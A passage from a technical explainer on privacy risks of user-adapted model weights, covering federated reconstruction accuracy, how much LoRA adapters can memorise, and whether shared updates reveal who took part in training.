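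*Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of the second and third kinds of training in a different setting, where many users' devices train a model together and each user's data stays on their device. Each device built its own private parameters with a few gradient steps, used them to compute an update to the shared parameters, and could then discard them. The model predicted 42.5 per cent of film ratings correctly when both loops used the same examples, and 43.3 per cent when they used separate ones. The experiments did not measure what the shared parameters had memorised.

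### What adapted weights reveal about a user

At test time, the privacy risk moves to the fast weights, which have trained on the user's own text. A full reset removes that risk if it also clears any momentum the inner loop has built up. But a service might send the adapted weights to another machine, or save them to avoid processing a long document again.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters can store between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could hold about 131,000 bits, enough for some 7,700 tokens of arbitrary text. Adapters on MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers. MemDLM and FocuSFT both put their adapters on MLP layers. The adapters in the study were trained for up to 256,000 steps, so an adapter that takes two steps on a document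 will hold far less.

Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in the answers of an ordinary fine-tuning task. Training on the answer tokens stored 92 per cent of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of those in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it. Many inner loops train directly on the user's tokens, which is more like training on the answer tokens than reinforcement learning. Even if a model fails to retrieve a passkey, its fast weights may not be safe to share, because someone who has them can still compare the probabilities of likely secrets.

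Keeping the adapted weights on the user's device removes one source of leaks. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, trained models to recognise people's movements from phone sensors and shared only the lower layers' updates with the server. On a dataset of 24 people, an attacker who saw those updates did little better than chance at telling who had taken part in training. The private layers stayed on each phone between rounds, so in this respect they were more like sinks than fast weights. In Federated Reconstruction, the private parameters don't have to persist, but the device still computes the shared update from the user's data, and that update may reveal some of it.
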